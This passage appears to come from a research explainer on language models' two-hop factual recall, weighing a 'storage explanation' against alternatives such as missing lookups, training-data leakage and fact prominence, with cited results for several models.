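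### How well does the storage explanation fit?

In the controlled studies, models fail where the explanation predicts. They can't combine two facts that they saw only separately in training, though they can sometimes combine a new first fact with a familiar second one. Ordinary models do better when lookups can run in parallel than when one depends on another, and sending a hidden state back to earlier layers lets them correctly answer many questions they had gotten wrong.

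Several other causes could produce much of the same pattern. A model might never have learned a second lookup, as may have happened with the invented biographies. It might find the bridge too late, or in a form that the second lookup can't use. Training on every word, as nearly all language models do, could also weaken composition, as it did in some small looped models. Balesni and colleagues tried to store invented facts in the right layers of Llama 3 8B, but failed for reasons that remain unclear.

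Scores of 37 to 64 per cent from memory can be consistent with the small transformers' score of zero on OOD facts, because the real facts in these tests may not be OOD. Pretraining text may contain both "Michelle Obama was born in 1964" and "Barack's wife, born in 1964, grew up in Chicago". The second sentence trains the model to retrieve her birth year from a description, just as a two-hop training question would. A famous person's facts are likely to occur in both kinds of sentence, while an obscure person's facts may occur only beside the name. The storage explanation would then predict that a model answers some questions correctly and fails on others, even when it knows every fact involved.

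Some of the successes may not involve composition, because the training text may state the combined answer. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but text on the web can mention such a link even when Wikidata does not record it.

Partial success does not refute the storage explanation, because the training text may have already used some of the facts as second hops. That possibility also makes the explanation hard to test on models whose training text is secret. If the explanation is right, models should do better on prominent facts, but the evidence is mixed. When Greenblatt switched to facts that seemed more prominent, Claude Opus 4 improved from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53. Even a consistent improvement would be ambiguous, because prominent facts are also easier to retrieve on their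 own. Separating the two effects would require counting how often the training text used each fact as a second hop.
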